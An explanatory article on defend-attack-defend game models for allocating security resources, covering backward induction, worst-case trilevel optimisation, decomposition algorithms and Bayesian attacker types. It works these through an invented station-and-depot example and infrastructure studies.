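# Defend-attack-defend games with private information in security resource allocation

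## What is a defend-attack-defend game, and how is it solved when nothing is hidden?

A defend-attack-defend game is a model of a conflict with three moves. A defender places limited protection, an attacker sees it and strikes, and the defender then responds to the damage. The model comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Analysts use it for security resource allocation, which means deciding where a fixed stock of guards, sensors, spare parts or medicine will do the most good when someone is trying to work around them. Some authors call the same model defender-attacker-defender. By convention, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he".

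The first defence is the protection that the defender places before any attack, and the second is her response, repair or redeployment afterwards. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) gives a simple example. A government stockpiles vaccines A and B but not C. Terrorists observe this and choose an infectious agent to release, and the government then distributes the vaccines it has. The stockpile reduces damage only through this third move, so a planner who ignored that move would see no reason to buy it.

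Ordinary risk analysis does not fit this kind of problem well. An engineer designing a sea wall can assign a probability to each wave height because the wall does not affect the weather. The US Department of Homeland Security applied this method to terrorism in a 2006 assessment of biological attacks, in which experts supplied probabilities for both sides' choices in an 18-stage tree. Brown and his co-authors objected that a fixed probability makes no sense for an opponent who can watch the defender's preparations and change his plan.

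### Where the model came from

The model took its standard form at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, were studying pipelines, borders and power grids. They began with two moves. An attacker with limited means knocks out parts of a network, and the operator then runs what is left as cheaply as she can, sending oil or current around the gaps. They admitted that "defender" was a misnomer for her at this stage, since she only operates the system. They then added an earlier move, in which she hardens as many parts as her budget allows before the attack.

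The attacker in these models sees which parts the defender has hardened and knows how she will run the damaged system. Both assumptions are strong, but they have some empirical support. Teams of military officer-students, playing the attacker and using only public sources, often found everything they needed to plan a devastating strike. According to a captured al Qaeda manual, such sources provide at least 80 percent of the information one wants about an enemy. The 2008 paper also argues that a government cannot hide investments on a national scale from its taxpayers, and therefore not from terrorists. That seems right for a vaccine stockpile but much less so for a single camera in a stairwell.

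In the 2006 model, an attack always disables an unhardened part and always fails against a hardened one. The model is also worst-case, because the attacker does the greatest harm he can. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) keeps the same three stages but adds uncertainty about whether the attacker manages to carry out the attack, whether the defender detects it, and how bad the consequences are. It demonstrates the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data.

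Two years later, *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, presented the general form of the game, in which each side has its own aims and its own estimate of the odds. The paper's main purpose is to advise a defender who does not know the attacker's aims and estimates, but it first sets out the standard solution for a defender who does.

### The moves in symbols

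The defender chooses a first defence $d_1$, the attacker chooses an attack $a$, the attack has an outcome $s$ (how far it succeeds), and the defender then chooses a second defence $d_2$. The outcome depends partly on chance, since a bomb may fail to go off or a guard may be looking the other way. The probability of each $s$ depends on $d_1$ and $a$. Rios and Rios Insua let the two sides disagree about these probabilities, so the defender has her estimate $p_D(s \mid d_1, a)$ and the attacker has his own, $p_A(s \mid d_1, a)$.

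Each player also has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the player prefers. The defender's utility, $u_D(d_1, s, d_2)$, depends on the effort she puts into protection, the success of the attack, and the effort and effect of her recovery. The attacker's utility, $u_A(a, s, d_2)$, depends on the effort of attacking and the harm that remains after her recovery. Neither knows $s$ in advance, so both judge their choices by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, a 0.8 chance of losing 100 and a 0.2 chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 80.

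Versions of the game differ slightly in what the defender sees before her last move. In Rios and Rios Insua, she responds to $d_1$ and $s$. In the template in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), she also sees the attack itself. The difference disappears if $s$ already records what the attacker hit.

The standard solution also requires both players' utility functions and probabilities to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The players may assign different probabilities, but each must know exactly what the other's are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Thomas Schelling in 1960 and John Harsanyi in 1967–68 argued that certain inferences people make about each other can't be explained without something like common knowledge.

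The third move requires the players to know more about each other. Banks and colleagues point out that in a game that ends after the attack, the defender must know the attacker's goals, but he doesn't need to know hers because he can see her decision. When she moves again after the attack, he has to predict her response, so he needs to know her utility function too.

### Solving from the last move back

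Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. Osborne (2004) describes the procedure in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*: find the best action at each of the last decisions, take those actions as given, find the best action at the decisions just before them, and continue back to the first decision. Rios and Rios Insua apply it as follows.

At the last move the attack is over and the defender can see $s$. Nothing is uncertain any more, so she takes the response with the highest utility:

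$$d_2^*(d_1, s) = \arg\max_{d_2} \; u_D(d_1, s, d_2).$$

Here "arg max" means the option that makes the quantity largest. The rule $d_2^*$ gives a second defence for every first defence and every outcome, including combinations that will never occur. Osborne requires the same of any strategy in a game with successive moves. The rule must be complete because the attacker decides by comparing what would follow from each of his options, most of which he will not take.

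One step earlier, before anyone knows whether the attack will succeed, each pair $(d_1, a)$ has an expected utility for the defender,

$$\psi_D(d_1, a) = \int u_D\big(d_1, s, d_2^*(d_1, s)\big)\, p_D(s \mid d_1, a)\, ds,$$

and one for the attacker,

$$\psi_A(d_1, a) = \int u_A\big(a, s, d_2^*(d_1, s)\big)\, p_A(s \mid d_1, a)\, ds.$$

Where there are only a few possible outcomes the integral is a sum. Her future response $d_2^*$ appears in both formulas, and this is where the attacker takes her recovery into account. Having seen $d_1$, he picks

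$$a^*(d_1) = \arg\max_{a} \; \psi_A(d_1, a),$$

and the defender, who can work out $a^*(d_1)$ for every first defence open to her, opens with

$$d_1^* = \arg\max_{d_1} \; \psi_D\big(d_1, a^*(d_1)\big).$$

Play then runs $d_1^*$, $a^*(d_1^*)$ and, once the outcome is in, $d_2^*(d_1^*, s)$.

If a player is indifferent between two actions, whoever moves earlier cannot deduce which one that player will choose. Osborne gives a small game in which backward induction leaves the opening move undecided for this reason. In a security setting, this matters when an attacker is indifferent between two targets that differ greatly in importance to the defender. The modeller then has to assume which one the attacker picks.

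### A station and a depot

In this invented example, a defender has one guard and two sites, a station and a depot. A successful strike does 100 damage at the station or 80 at the depot. A strike succeeds with probability 0.2 at the guarded site and 0.8 at the other. After a successful strike on the station, the defender can pay 10 for repairs that cut the damage there to 30. No useful repair is available for the depot. The attacker can strike once and wants to maximize the damage left after recovery. The defender wants to minimize expected loss, including the cost of repairs. All of this is common knowledge.

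Suppose first that repair is impossible. With the guard at the station, the attacker expects $0.2 \times 100 = 20$ from striking the station and $0.8 \times 80 = 64$ from striking the depot, so he strikes the depot and the defender loses 64 on average. With the guard at the depot, he expects $0.8 \times 100 = 80$ from the station and $0.2 \times 80 = 16$ from the depot, so he strikes the station and she loses 80 on average. She should therefore guard the station.

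When the defender can repair, we solve the game backward from her last move. After a hit on the station, she loses 100 if she does nothing and $30 + 10 = 40$ if she repairs, so she repairs. The attacker foresees this, so a successful strike on the station is worth 30 to him, while one on the depot is still worth 80.

| Guard at | Strike on | Chance of success | Defender's loss, no repair possible | Damage left, with repair | Defender's loss, with repair |
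|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Station | 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Station | Depot | 0.8 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Depot | Station | 0.8 | 80 | 24 | 32 |
| Depot | Depot | 0.2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The last three columns are expected values. With the guard at the station, the attacker still prefers the depot, 64 against 6, and the defender still loses 64. With the guard at the depot, he still prefers the station, 24 against 16, but her expected loss is now $0.8 \times 40 = 32$. The second defence therefore changes the best place for the guard from the station to the depot, because she can repair the station but not the depot.

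The example also supports the complaint about fixed probabilities. An expert could not give a single probability of a strike on the depot, because it is 1 if the guard stands at the station and 0 if he stands at the depot.

If the repair bill is $c$ instead of 10, the reversal holds as long as $c$ is under 50, because a defender who guards the depot then expects to lose $0.8 \times (30 + c)$, which is less than 64. For bills between 50 and 70, she would still repair the station after a strike, because $30 + c$ is less than 100, but she would do better to guard the station in the first place. Above 70, she would not repair it.

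Counting recovery is most likely to change the best defence when some targets are much easier to restore than others. Brown, Carlyle and Wood observe that if mitigation always removes the same percentage of the damage, whatever the defence and the attack, the best investment stays the same and only the loss shrinks. In the station and depot example, if free repairs cut the damage at both sites by 70 percent, guarding the station would lose 19.2 and guarding the depot 24, so the guard would stay at the station. In their own numerical illustration, with six defence strategies, three attacks and two kinds of mitigation, recovery never changes the best strategy at any of the budgets they report. It lowers expected damage from 10 to 9 on a budget of 2, from 8 to 6.5 on a budget of 3 and from 5 to 3.5 on a budget of 5. Their example of recovery changing the best strategy is the vaccine stockpile.

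Any ranking of sites by value would have sent the guard to the station. The 2006 paper raises a related objection to the military habit of making a prioritised list of assets to defend. Such a list adds one asset at a time, but the best set of three assets may have nothing in common with the best set of two. For example, a town with money for one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but if it could afford a second, it would station both elsewhere.

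### Responses that deter

The repair in the example influences the attacker because he expects it, and he expects it because the defender would want to do it. If the repair cost 75, she would lose 105 by rebuilding after a strike and only 100 by not rebuilding. She could still announce that she would rebuild the station whatever happened, to make it look like a poor target. But the attacker can do the same sum, so he would ignore the announcement and count the station at its full 100.

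A low repair bill can deter an attack. Suppose, for this point only, that attacking costs the attacker the equivalent of 30 units of damage. With a repair bill of 10 and the guard at the depot, he expects 24 from striking the station and 16 from striking the depot. Neither covers his cost, so he does not attack and the defender loses nothing. With a repair bill of 75 and the guard still at the depot, he expects 80 from the station, a net gain of 50, so he attacks. The defender therefore has to guard the station instead, and she loses 64 when he strikes the depot.

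Oddly, the defender in the second case would gain a great deal from being forced to repair. Suppose she signs a contract that fines her 10 if she leaves the station in ruins. Rebuilding then costs her 105 and not rebuilding costs her 110, so she would rebuild after an attack. The attacker knows this and stays at home, so she never pays for the repair or the fine. The contract helps her because it commits her in advance to repairing. Common knowledge of the contract also matters, because the attacker stays away only if he knows about it, and the defender can count on being left alone only if she knows that he knows.

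Osborne illustrates the general point with a firm that threatens to fight any newcomer to its market. If fighting would hurt the firm more than giving way, it has no incentive to fight once the newcomer has arrived, so the threat is not credible. If the firm could commit in advance to fighting, it would keep the newcomer out.

Another of his games has the same order of moves as defend-attack-defend, with one player moving both before and after the other. Player 1 can stop immediately and get 2, leaving player 2 with nothing. If she continues, player 2 can either end the game, with 3 for her and 1 for himself, or give her the last move. She would then choose between 1 for herself and 2 for him, or nothing for either. She would take the 1. Player 2 foresees this and would give her the last move to get his 2, so she does best to stop at the start and get 2. If she could commit in advance to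 the choice that leaves both with nothing, player 2 would end the game and she would get 3. She cannot make that commitment because, at the last move, she would prefer 1 to nothing.

A Nash equilibrium, the older solution concept in game theory, is a pair of plans such that neither player gains by changing his own plan while the other's stays fixed. This condition tests whole plans before play begins, so it allows a threat that would be foolish to carry out, provided play never reaches the point where the player would have to do so. Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each plan to be the best available at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In a defend-attack-defend game with nothing hidden and a single best choice at each step, backward induction finds exactly this equilibrium.

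Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) show how much the refinement matters. A challenger may escalate a crisis, a defender may resist, and the challenger may then attack or back down. The challenger loses 10 by backing down. A weak challenger would lose 12 by attacking, so he would back down. The defender therefore resists, and the challenger does better not to escalate. A tough challenger would lose only 1 by attacking, so he would attack. The defender would lose 15 in a war but only 10 by yielding, so the defender yields, and the challenger escalates and wins. The two games have the same three Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. Backward induction gives them different solutions only because the two challengers would act differently at the last move, which is not reached in either solution.

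### What either side may hide

In Slantchev's game, the defender knows whether her challenger is weak or tough. If she did not, he would have private information, which is information that matters to the outcome and that only one side knows. Harsanyi describes private information using types. An attacker type is one possible version of the attacker, fixed by his aims, means and beliefs, and only the attacker knows which type he is. To compute $a^*(d_1)$ by backward induction, the defender must know every term of the attacker's problem, so the attacker could have private information about any of them.

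- His aims, in $u_A$. He may want casualties, money, publicity or the loss of one particular site, and he may or may not care what it costs him.
- His budget, which decides the attacks he has to choose from. Brown, Carlyle and their colleagues conceded in 2006 that the defender may be guessing at this, and advised solving the model over a range of attack budgets.
- His skill, and his own opinion of it. The first affects the true odds of success and the second is $p_A$. An attacker who overrates himself may go for a target that a better-informed one would leave alone.
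- His beliefs about the response. Under common knowledge he forecasts $d_2$ perfectly. Without it he has only his own probabilities for what she will do after each outcome, and she has to guess at those.

The defender may also conceal how vulnerable each site is, where she has put some of her protection, or how quickly she can recover. Rios and Rios Insua note that vulnerabilities can be hard to conceal, because the attacker may infer from how she distributes her visible defences which sites she thinks are weak or valuable.

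They regard common knowledge as unrealistic for counterterrorism, where each side tries to hide its aims and beliefs from the other. In the example of the station and the depot, the best first defence depends on the attacker's aims. Suppose that the attacker cares only about being seen to hit the station, and would strike it wherever the guard stood. Guarding the depot still loses 32, but guarding the station now loses only $0.2 \times 40 = 8$, so the best first defence is again to guard the station.

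## Can the defender ignore what the attacker hides by planning for the worst attack?

A defender who does not know whether the attacker is after casualties, money or one famous building can assume that he will do whatever would hurt her most. She works out how bad that would be under each possible first defence, then chooses the defence under which it is least bad. This is the worst-case model, also called trilevel because it nests three decisions inside one another. It gives her a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker wants or believes, but the guarantee still depends on what he is able to do, which he may also be hiding.

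### Three nested decisions

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, wrote the whole model in one line. In the notation that Brown and colleagues used a year later, it is

$$\min_{w \in W} \;\; \max_{x \in X(w)} \;\; \min_{y \in Y(x)} \;\; c\,y.$$

Here $w$ is the first defence, $x$ is the attack and $y$ is the second defence, which earlier formulas called $d_1$, $a$ and $d_2$. The line is easiest to read from right to left.

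After attack $x$, the defender chooses a plan $y$ for operating whatever is left. For a pipeline company, $y$ is the amount of oil to send down each segment. The set $Y(x)$ contains the plans that are still possible, and $c$ gives the cost of each activity, including a penalty for customers who go without. She picks the plan with the lowest total cost, $cy$.

The defender first chooses $w$, a string of ones and zeros recording which parts she hardens, from the set $W$ of plans that she can afford. The attacker can then choose any attack in $X(w)$, the set of attacks that he has the means to carry out and that her hardening has not blocked. He knows that she will respond in the way that keeps her cost lowest, so he picks the attack that makes this lowest cost as high as possible.

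All three decisions raise or lower the same number, the defender's loss. Unlike in the general game, the attacker has no utility function or probabilities of his own, because his gain is her loss.

Brown and colleagues note that two levels are enough when the value of each asset is easy to state separately, as when a city assigns a fixed value to each subway station it guards. The third level is needed when the value of one part depends on which others survive. For example, a pipeline segment may have no value until a parallel segment is shut, when it becomes very valuable.

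In the invented example of the station and the depot, $w$ is the guard's position, $x$ is the site the attacker strikes, and $y$ is the decision whether to repair. Since a strike may fail, the defender minimises her expected loss. Under the worst attack, that loss is 64 with the guard at the station and 32 with the guard at the depot, so she guards the depot, as before.

### What the guarantee covers

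Brown and colleagues call it "strong but prudent" to assume that the attacker understands the system perfectly and uses this knowledge to do the most harm. If the attacker understands the system poorly or carries out the plan badly, the defender can only do better than they calculated.

The argument takes one line of mathematics. Write $L(w,x)$ for the defender's loss from attack $x$ once she has responded as well as she can. Whatever attack $x'$ he actually makes, and for whatever reason,

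$$L(w,x') \;\le\; \max_{x \in X(w)} L(w,x).$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the defender's expected loss. With the guard at the depot, the bound is 32. She loses 32 if the attacker always strikes the station, 16 if he always strikes the depot, 24 on average if he tosses a coin to choose between them, and nothing if he stays at home. She can't tell which attacker she faces, but the bound holds for all of them.

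So an attacker who knows less than the model assumes cannot break the guarantee, though he may do far less damage than it allows. In *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) compared the worst attacks on a railway network with 10,000 random attacks of each size. As the attacks grew larger, even the most damaging random one fell far short of the worst. They made the comparison to warn analysts against searching for the worst case by sampling, but it also suggests that an attacker who picked his targets blindly would rarely do close to the maximum damage. The case for assuming a well-informed attacker therefore rests on evidence that attackers can be well informed, such as the officer-students who planned devastating strikes from public sources.

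An attacker with other aims cannot push the loss above the worst-case ceiling either, but he can make the defender waste money. Suppose again that he cares only about being seen to hit the station. The defender then loses 32 if she guards the depot, but would lose only 8 if she guarded the station. A second guard would let her cover both sites and cut the worst-case loss from 32 to 16, so a worst-case planner would pay up to 16 for one. Against this attacker the second guard is worth nothing, because a single guard at the station already holds the loss to 8. The worst-case model also leaves out deterrence. If attacking costs the attacker 30, one guard at the depot and a cheap repair are enough to deter him, and the second guard is again worth nothing.

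The guarantee fails when the attacker can do more than the model allows. The ceiling of 32 assumes one strike. If the guard is at the depot and the attacker can hit both sites, the defender's expected loss is $32 + 16 = 48$. Hidden skill can also push the loss above the ceiling. If his strikes on the guarded depot succeed half the time instead of one time in five, her expected loss from that attack is 40. The inequality covers only the attacks in $X(w)$, at the odds the analyst has assumed, so a defender who plans for the worst attack still has to consider the attacker's hidden capabilities, even though she can ignore his hidden goals.

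Planners do set the limit too low. Alderson and colleagues asked the operator of an electric grid about losing several major components at once. He answered, "Oh, that just can't happen," since single failures had been rare and quick to fix. They contrast this with the Union Pacific Railroad, which between June 1997 and December 1998 suffered a derailment in a key yard outside Houston, unscheduled maintenance on an important regional line, labour trouble on the neighbouring Mexican railroad and unusual conditions at competing railroads. Together these events nearly bankrupted the company, though no enemy had arranged them. Analysing which few track segments would be worst to lose might have shown the danger in advance.

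The model also takes for granted that the defender will respond as well as she possibly can, and here an error makes things worse for her. The 2005 paper by Brown and colleagues finds no difficulty in this assumption. It says that a simple adjustment can allow for some kinds of inefficiency, and that more general models of a bungling operator would be hard to solve and harder to justify. That is reasonable for a grid operator who solves the same problem thousands of times a day, and less so for a repair crew that has never faced an attack. In the station and depot example, let $q$ be the probability that the crew is available when she needs it, and suppose that she pays nothing if it is not. With the guard at the depot, a strike on the station now costs her

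$$0.8 \times \big(40q + 100(1-q)\big) = 80 - 48q.$$

This is below 64, her loss with the guard at the station, as long as $q$ is above one third, so guarding the depot is still better even if the crew is fairly unreliable. But her loss is no longer capped at 32, and at $q = 0.5$ it is 56. If the attacker could also disable the crew, $q$ would fall to zero and her loss would be 80, so she would have done better to guard the station.

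### Why not use probabilities?

A planner could avoid some of the waste by giving each attack a probability. The 2005 paper rejects this for homeland security. It argues that military planners have long experience of judging which attack an enemy will choose, but civilian planners do not, so civilians must plan for what is possible instead of what someone subjectively judges likely.

Alderson and colleagues add that nobody can validate a probability model of a deliberate attacker, whereas a model of the weather can be checked against records, a criticism they take from the US National Research Council. They also argue that a system is resilient to a set of events only if it performs well in all of them, including the unlikely ones. Its average performance can be good even if one event in the set would be catastrophic.

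These are good reasons to distrust a made-up probability, but the worst-case model also relies on a judgement about what is likely. To set the attack budget, Brown and colleagues ask whether anyone can really believe that terrorists could strike more than ten electric substations in a region at the same time, and suggest ten as a conservative limit. This judgement is cruder than a full set of probabilities and probably easier to get right, but the model's guarantee is only as good as that judgement. The model also gives a defender no way to use solid evidence about the attacker's aims, whereas a method that weighs possible attackers by probability would.

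Most defenders face accidents as well as attacks. Alderson and colleagues report that the parts of a system that matter most under random failure often differ from those that matter most under the worst attack. In 2014, they considered how to combine the two an open research question.

### Finding the best defence

When there are only a few options, an analyst can try every combination. Alderson and colleagues consider protecting three of the seven bridges in the San Francisco Bay area against an attack on two. There are 35 possible defences and 21 possible attacks, so the analyst needs to solve a traffic model 735 times. Larger systems need a more efficient method, usually decomposition, which replaces one large problem with two smaller ones that the analyst solves in turn. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) develops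 this method for a transportation network.

The idea is to keep a list of attacks that starts short and grows only when it has to.

1. Choose any affordable defence to begin with.
2. Find the worst attack on that defence, allowing for the best response. This is the subproblem.
3. Add that attack to the list.
4. Find the best defence against the attacks on the list, ignoring all others. This is the master problem.
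5. Go back to step 2 with the new defence, and stop when the two bounds described below meet.

If the list holds $K$ attacks $\hat{x}^1, \dots, \hat{x}^K$, and $f(w,x,y)$ is the defender's loss, the master problem is

$$\min_{w,\; y^1, \dots, y^K,\; z} \; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge f(w, \hat{x}^k, y^k) \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

The number $z$ must be at least as large as the loss from every listed attack, so minimizing $z$ minimizes the worst of those losses. The defender chooses only one first defence $w$, because she commits to it before she knows which attack is coming. She chooses a separate response $y^k$ for each attack, because she sees the attack before responding.

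The subproblem gives the worst-case loss of a defence the defender could adopt, so the lowest such loss found so far is an upper bound on the best achievable loss. The master problem lets the attacker use only the attacks on the list, which cannot increase the defender's loss, so its value is a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, no other defence has a lower worst-case loss than the best one found.

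For the station and the depot, the list starts empty, the lower bound starts at 0 because no loss can be negative, and the guard starts at the station.

| Round | Attacks on the list | Guard at | Lower bound | Worst attack on this defence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Station | 0 | Depot, loss 64 | 64 |
| 2 | Depot | Depot | 16 | Station, loss 32 | 32 |
| 3 | Depot, station | Depot | 32 | Not needed | 32 |

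In round 2 the list contains only the attack on the depot. Guarding the station against it loses 64 and guarding the depot loses 16, so the guard moves to the depot and the lower bound rises to 16. The attacker now prefers to strike the station, for a loss of 32. In round 3 the master problem includes both attacks. Guarding the station would lose the larger of 64 and 8, and guarding the depot the larger of 16 and 32. Guarding the depot is still better, and the lower bound reaches 32, so the search ends. In a game this small the method saves no work, since it has evaluated every combination of guard and strike.

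### Why the search ends, and why it can be slow

If the subproblem finds an attack that is already on the list, the master problem included that attack when it produced the current defence, so the lower bound is at least the loss the attack causes. That loss is also the defence's worst case, so the upper bound is no higher and the two bounds are equal. Every round before the last must therefore add a new attack, and because there are finitely many attacks, the algorithm stops.

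In practice, analysts often stop solving each problem once the answer is close enough, and the search can then return to old attacks without closing the gap between the bounds. Alderson and colleagues handle this by temporarily forbidding the exact attack that recurred, which forces the search to find a different one. They don't update the bounds while any attack is forbidden, because a bound computed that way may be wrong.

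A finite number of combinations can still be too many to check one by one. Brown and Craparo (2023), in *Implementing Defender-Attacker-Operator (DAO) Optimization*, study the movement of US army units from their bases to ports and airports over a network of 1,229 locations. With six defences, 14 attacks and 1,236 things to defend or strike, there are about $10^{48}$ combinations. The decomposition examines very few of them, but each step takes a lot of computation.

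In the subproblem, the attacker chooses an attack and the operator responds. Analysts often solve it by keeping a second list, of operating plans. They find the attack that does the most harm against the plans on the list, then find the operator's best plan for that attack and add it to the list. When the operator's problem is a linear program, meaning that its costs and limits are linear and its quantities can vary continuously, analysts can instead merge the two levels into one by replacing the operator's problem with its dual. The dual is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value as the original minimisation, so attacker and operator are then both maximising. This method does not work if the operator has to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot.

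Even then, the attacker's problem can be hard to solve. In *Edge downgrades in the Maximal Covering Location Problem*, Baldomero-Naranjo, Kalcsics and Rodríguez-Chía (2025) considered a planner who places facilities within reach of as many people as possible, and an attacker who then lengthens the roads. They proved that the attacker's problem is NP-hard even when the facilities are fixed, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. They therefore used a heuristic, which looks for good answers without proving that they are the best.

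The master problem has a different weakness. It needs a complete copy of the operator's decisions for every attack on the list, because she responds to each attack separately. In the largest case that Brown and Craparo report, with 40 army units, the master problem had about two million constraints by the second round. They still solved it in about six minutes on a portable workstation, stopping with a gap of 8 percent between the bounds, within their 10 percent tolerance. When they divided the same kind of plan into 50 daily periods, the operator's decisions multiplied roughly fifty-fold, and they concluded that what they learned was not worth the computing time, even on much more powerful servers.

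Brown and Craparo tested a simple rule of thumb in which the defender protects the six components where an attack would cause the most delay, the attacker strikes the 14 worst of those that remain, and the operator reroutes. In their two smallest cases the rule beat the decomposition, which had stopped early at its tolerance. In the case with 30 units, the rule left delays 22 percent above normal, against 7 percent for the decomposition. An analyst with only the rule could not have told the good results from the bad one, because rules of thumb and random sampling do not supply a lower bound to compare against.

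For games in which the operator uses only the targets that survive, *Best Response Intersection* proves a limit on how many times its algorithm must find the attacker's best reply. If the defender can protect at most $k$ targets and the attacker can strike at most $z$, the limit is $\binom{k+z}{k}$, however many targets there are. With six defences and 14 attacks, that is 38,760. Such a limit is plausible because a defence that protects none of the targets in the current worst attack leaves that attack available and just as harmful. Any improvement must protect at least one of them, so the search never has to consider all the targets at once. Finding each reply may still take a long time.

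### When the attack budget is unknown

The worst-case model requires an estimate of the attacker's budget, which he has reason to hide, so Brown and colleagues advise solving the model over a range of budgets. In the station and depot example, the attacker can make one or two strikes. With one strike, the defender loses 64 by guarding the station and 32 by guarding the depot. With two strikes, the losses are 72 and 48, respectively. Guarding the depot is better in both cases, so the defender needs to know the budget only to judge how large the loss could be.

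For a larger system the results form a set of curves, which Alderson and colleagues draw for a railway. Their data go back to Harris and Ross (1955), a once-secret study for the RAND Corporation of how much traffic the Soviet rail network could carry. Specialists at the time mostly treated a network as a set of separate through lines. Harris and Ross objected that even if an enemy cut all of these lines, the railway might still reroute the traffic (the third move of the game).

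The version in Alderson and colleagues is a rail network that joins a starting station to a destination through many intermediate stations. Each section of track has a limit in tons, and cargo can change direction at a station but cannot pile up there. The defender wants to move as much cargo as possible, so the order of maximizing and minimizing is reversed. She hardens track to maximize the flow, the attacker destroys track to minimize it, and she then reroutes cargo to maximize it again. The attacker cannot destroy hardened track, and destroyed track carries nothing.

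The model subtracts two tons from the defender's score for every ton she sends over a damaged section of track. Using the section always loses her more than it delivers, so the results are the same as if it were closed. Operating plans that the algorithm found earlier remain valid but score lower, whereas closing the track could make them impossible and stall the computation.

The undamaged network can carry 163,000 tons. If the defender hardens nothing, the worst attack on four sections cuts this to about 50,000 tons, and the worst attack on seven cuts it to zero. The decline is close to linear, averaging about 23,000 tons per section attacked. Hardening six sections chosen by the trilevel model raises the flow after four attacks to just over 80,000 tons, preserving roughly 30,000 of the 113,000 tons otherwise lost.

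Hardening does more to prevent a complete shutdown. With two hardened sections, the attacker needs ten attacks instead of seven to stop all traffic. With six hardened sections, about a fifth of the original capacity survives any ten attacks. A defender who needs some trains to get through would therefore value the same six defences much more than one who needs most trains to get through. These figures are for capacity immediately after the attack, before any repairs, and assume that hardened track never fails.

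Curves like these let the defender see what each guess about the attacker's budget implies, but they do not give her a single plan, because the best defence can change completely from one budget to the next. The same is true of her own budget, as with the town that moves its bomb-disposal truck out of the centre once it can afford a second. Suppose, for illustration, that the town is a straight street 12 km long, with emergencies equally likely anywhere along it. One truck does best at the midpoint, where the average distance to an emergency is 3 km. Two trucks do best at 3 km and 9 km from one end, which reduces the average to 1.5 km. If the town keeps its first truck at the midpoint, the best place for the second is 2 km from either end, and the average is 2 km.

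The same thing happens with hardening, because the value of protecting one part depends on which others are safe. But it does not happen in every system. Alderson and colleagues analysed a real but unnamed electric power system in which the best defence against ten attackers kept the sites already chosen and added one more each time the defender's budget rose, from one site to five. The worst attacks on that system did not build up this way, and some targets included at one attack budget were dropped at the next.

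Decision makers usually prefer to add to last year's fortifications rather than abandon them. An analyst can produce such a plan by fixing the earlier choices before solving for the next budget. Alderson and colleagues accept that these plans may be easier to present, but warn that only solving the unrestricted problem shows how much better the defender could have done. For the town with two trucks, the unrestricted plan is better by half a kilometre on the average call.

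## How should the defender choose when the attacker may be one of several types?

A defender who has some evidence about what the attacker wants can list the types of attacker she might face, give each a probability, and work out what each would do. If those probabilities are common knowledge between the two sides, they are playing a Bayesian game.

### Types and a shared lottery

When two players do not know each other's payoffs, their reasoning can lead to an endless regress, which Harsanyi (1967) described in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Player 1's choice depends on what he thinks player 2 wants, but also on what he thinks she thinks he wants, because that affects what she will do, and so on through further levels of belief. An analyst could try to write down a probability distribution for every level, but Harsanyi expected any such model to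 be extremely cumbersome.

Harsanyi replaced the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player. Each player sees only his own type, but everyone knows the odds. Harsanyi called these odds the basic probability distribution, and later authors call them the common prior. From the prior and his own type, a player can work out how likely each type of opponent is, what that opponent believes, and so on up the levels, so one distribution replaces infinitely many. The players don't have to believe that a lottery took place. Harsanyi also suggested thinking of each player as a random draw from an imaginary population of people in that player's position.

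An attacker's type can include his hidden capabilities as well as his hidden goals. If an attacker cannot carry out a particular attack, the analyst models it as available to him, but with a payoff so low that he would never choose it. An attacker who can strike two sites in one night is then another type. This matters because hidden capabilities made the worst-case guarantee fail.

When the players move one after another, the usual solution for such a game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a plan for every type of every player and beliefs about the other side's type at each point where someone moves. Each plan must be the best available at every point, given those beliefs and the other plans. The beliefs must follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, wherever the plans make that possible. For example, if only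 one type of attacker would ever strike a depot, a defender who sees a strike there knows she faces that type.

### One optimisation

The defend-attack-defend game is simpler than this when only the attacker has private information and the game ends with the recovery. At her last move, the defender picks the response $d_2$ that maximises $u_D(d_1, s, d_2)$, which does not depend on the attacker's type. The attack may well have revealed his type, but her beliefs about it do not affect her response, just as the best way to repair a ruined station does not depend on who ruined it. He therefore gains nothing by disguising himself, and he can predict her response without knowing what she believes about him.

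So each type $\theta$ has a problem of his own to solve. He sees the first defence, forecasts the recovery, and picks his best attack:

$$a^*_\theta(d_1) = \arg\max_a \; \psi_A^\theta(d_1, a).$$

The defender weighs the results by the probability $\pi(\theta)$ of each type:

$$d_1^* = \arg\max_{d_1} \; \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, \psi_D\big(d_1, a^*_\theta(d_1)\big).$$

This is a single optimisation, with each type's reply worked out beforehand. This approach fails if the attacker's type affects what recovery can achieve. For example, some bombers leave a second device to hit the rescue crew, and some intruders leave themselves another way into the network. The defender then has to infer the attacker's type from the attack, and the attacker has a reason to mislead her.

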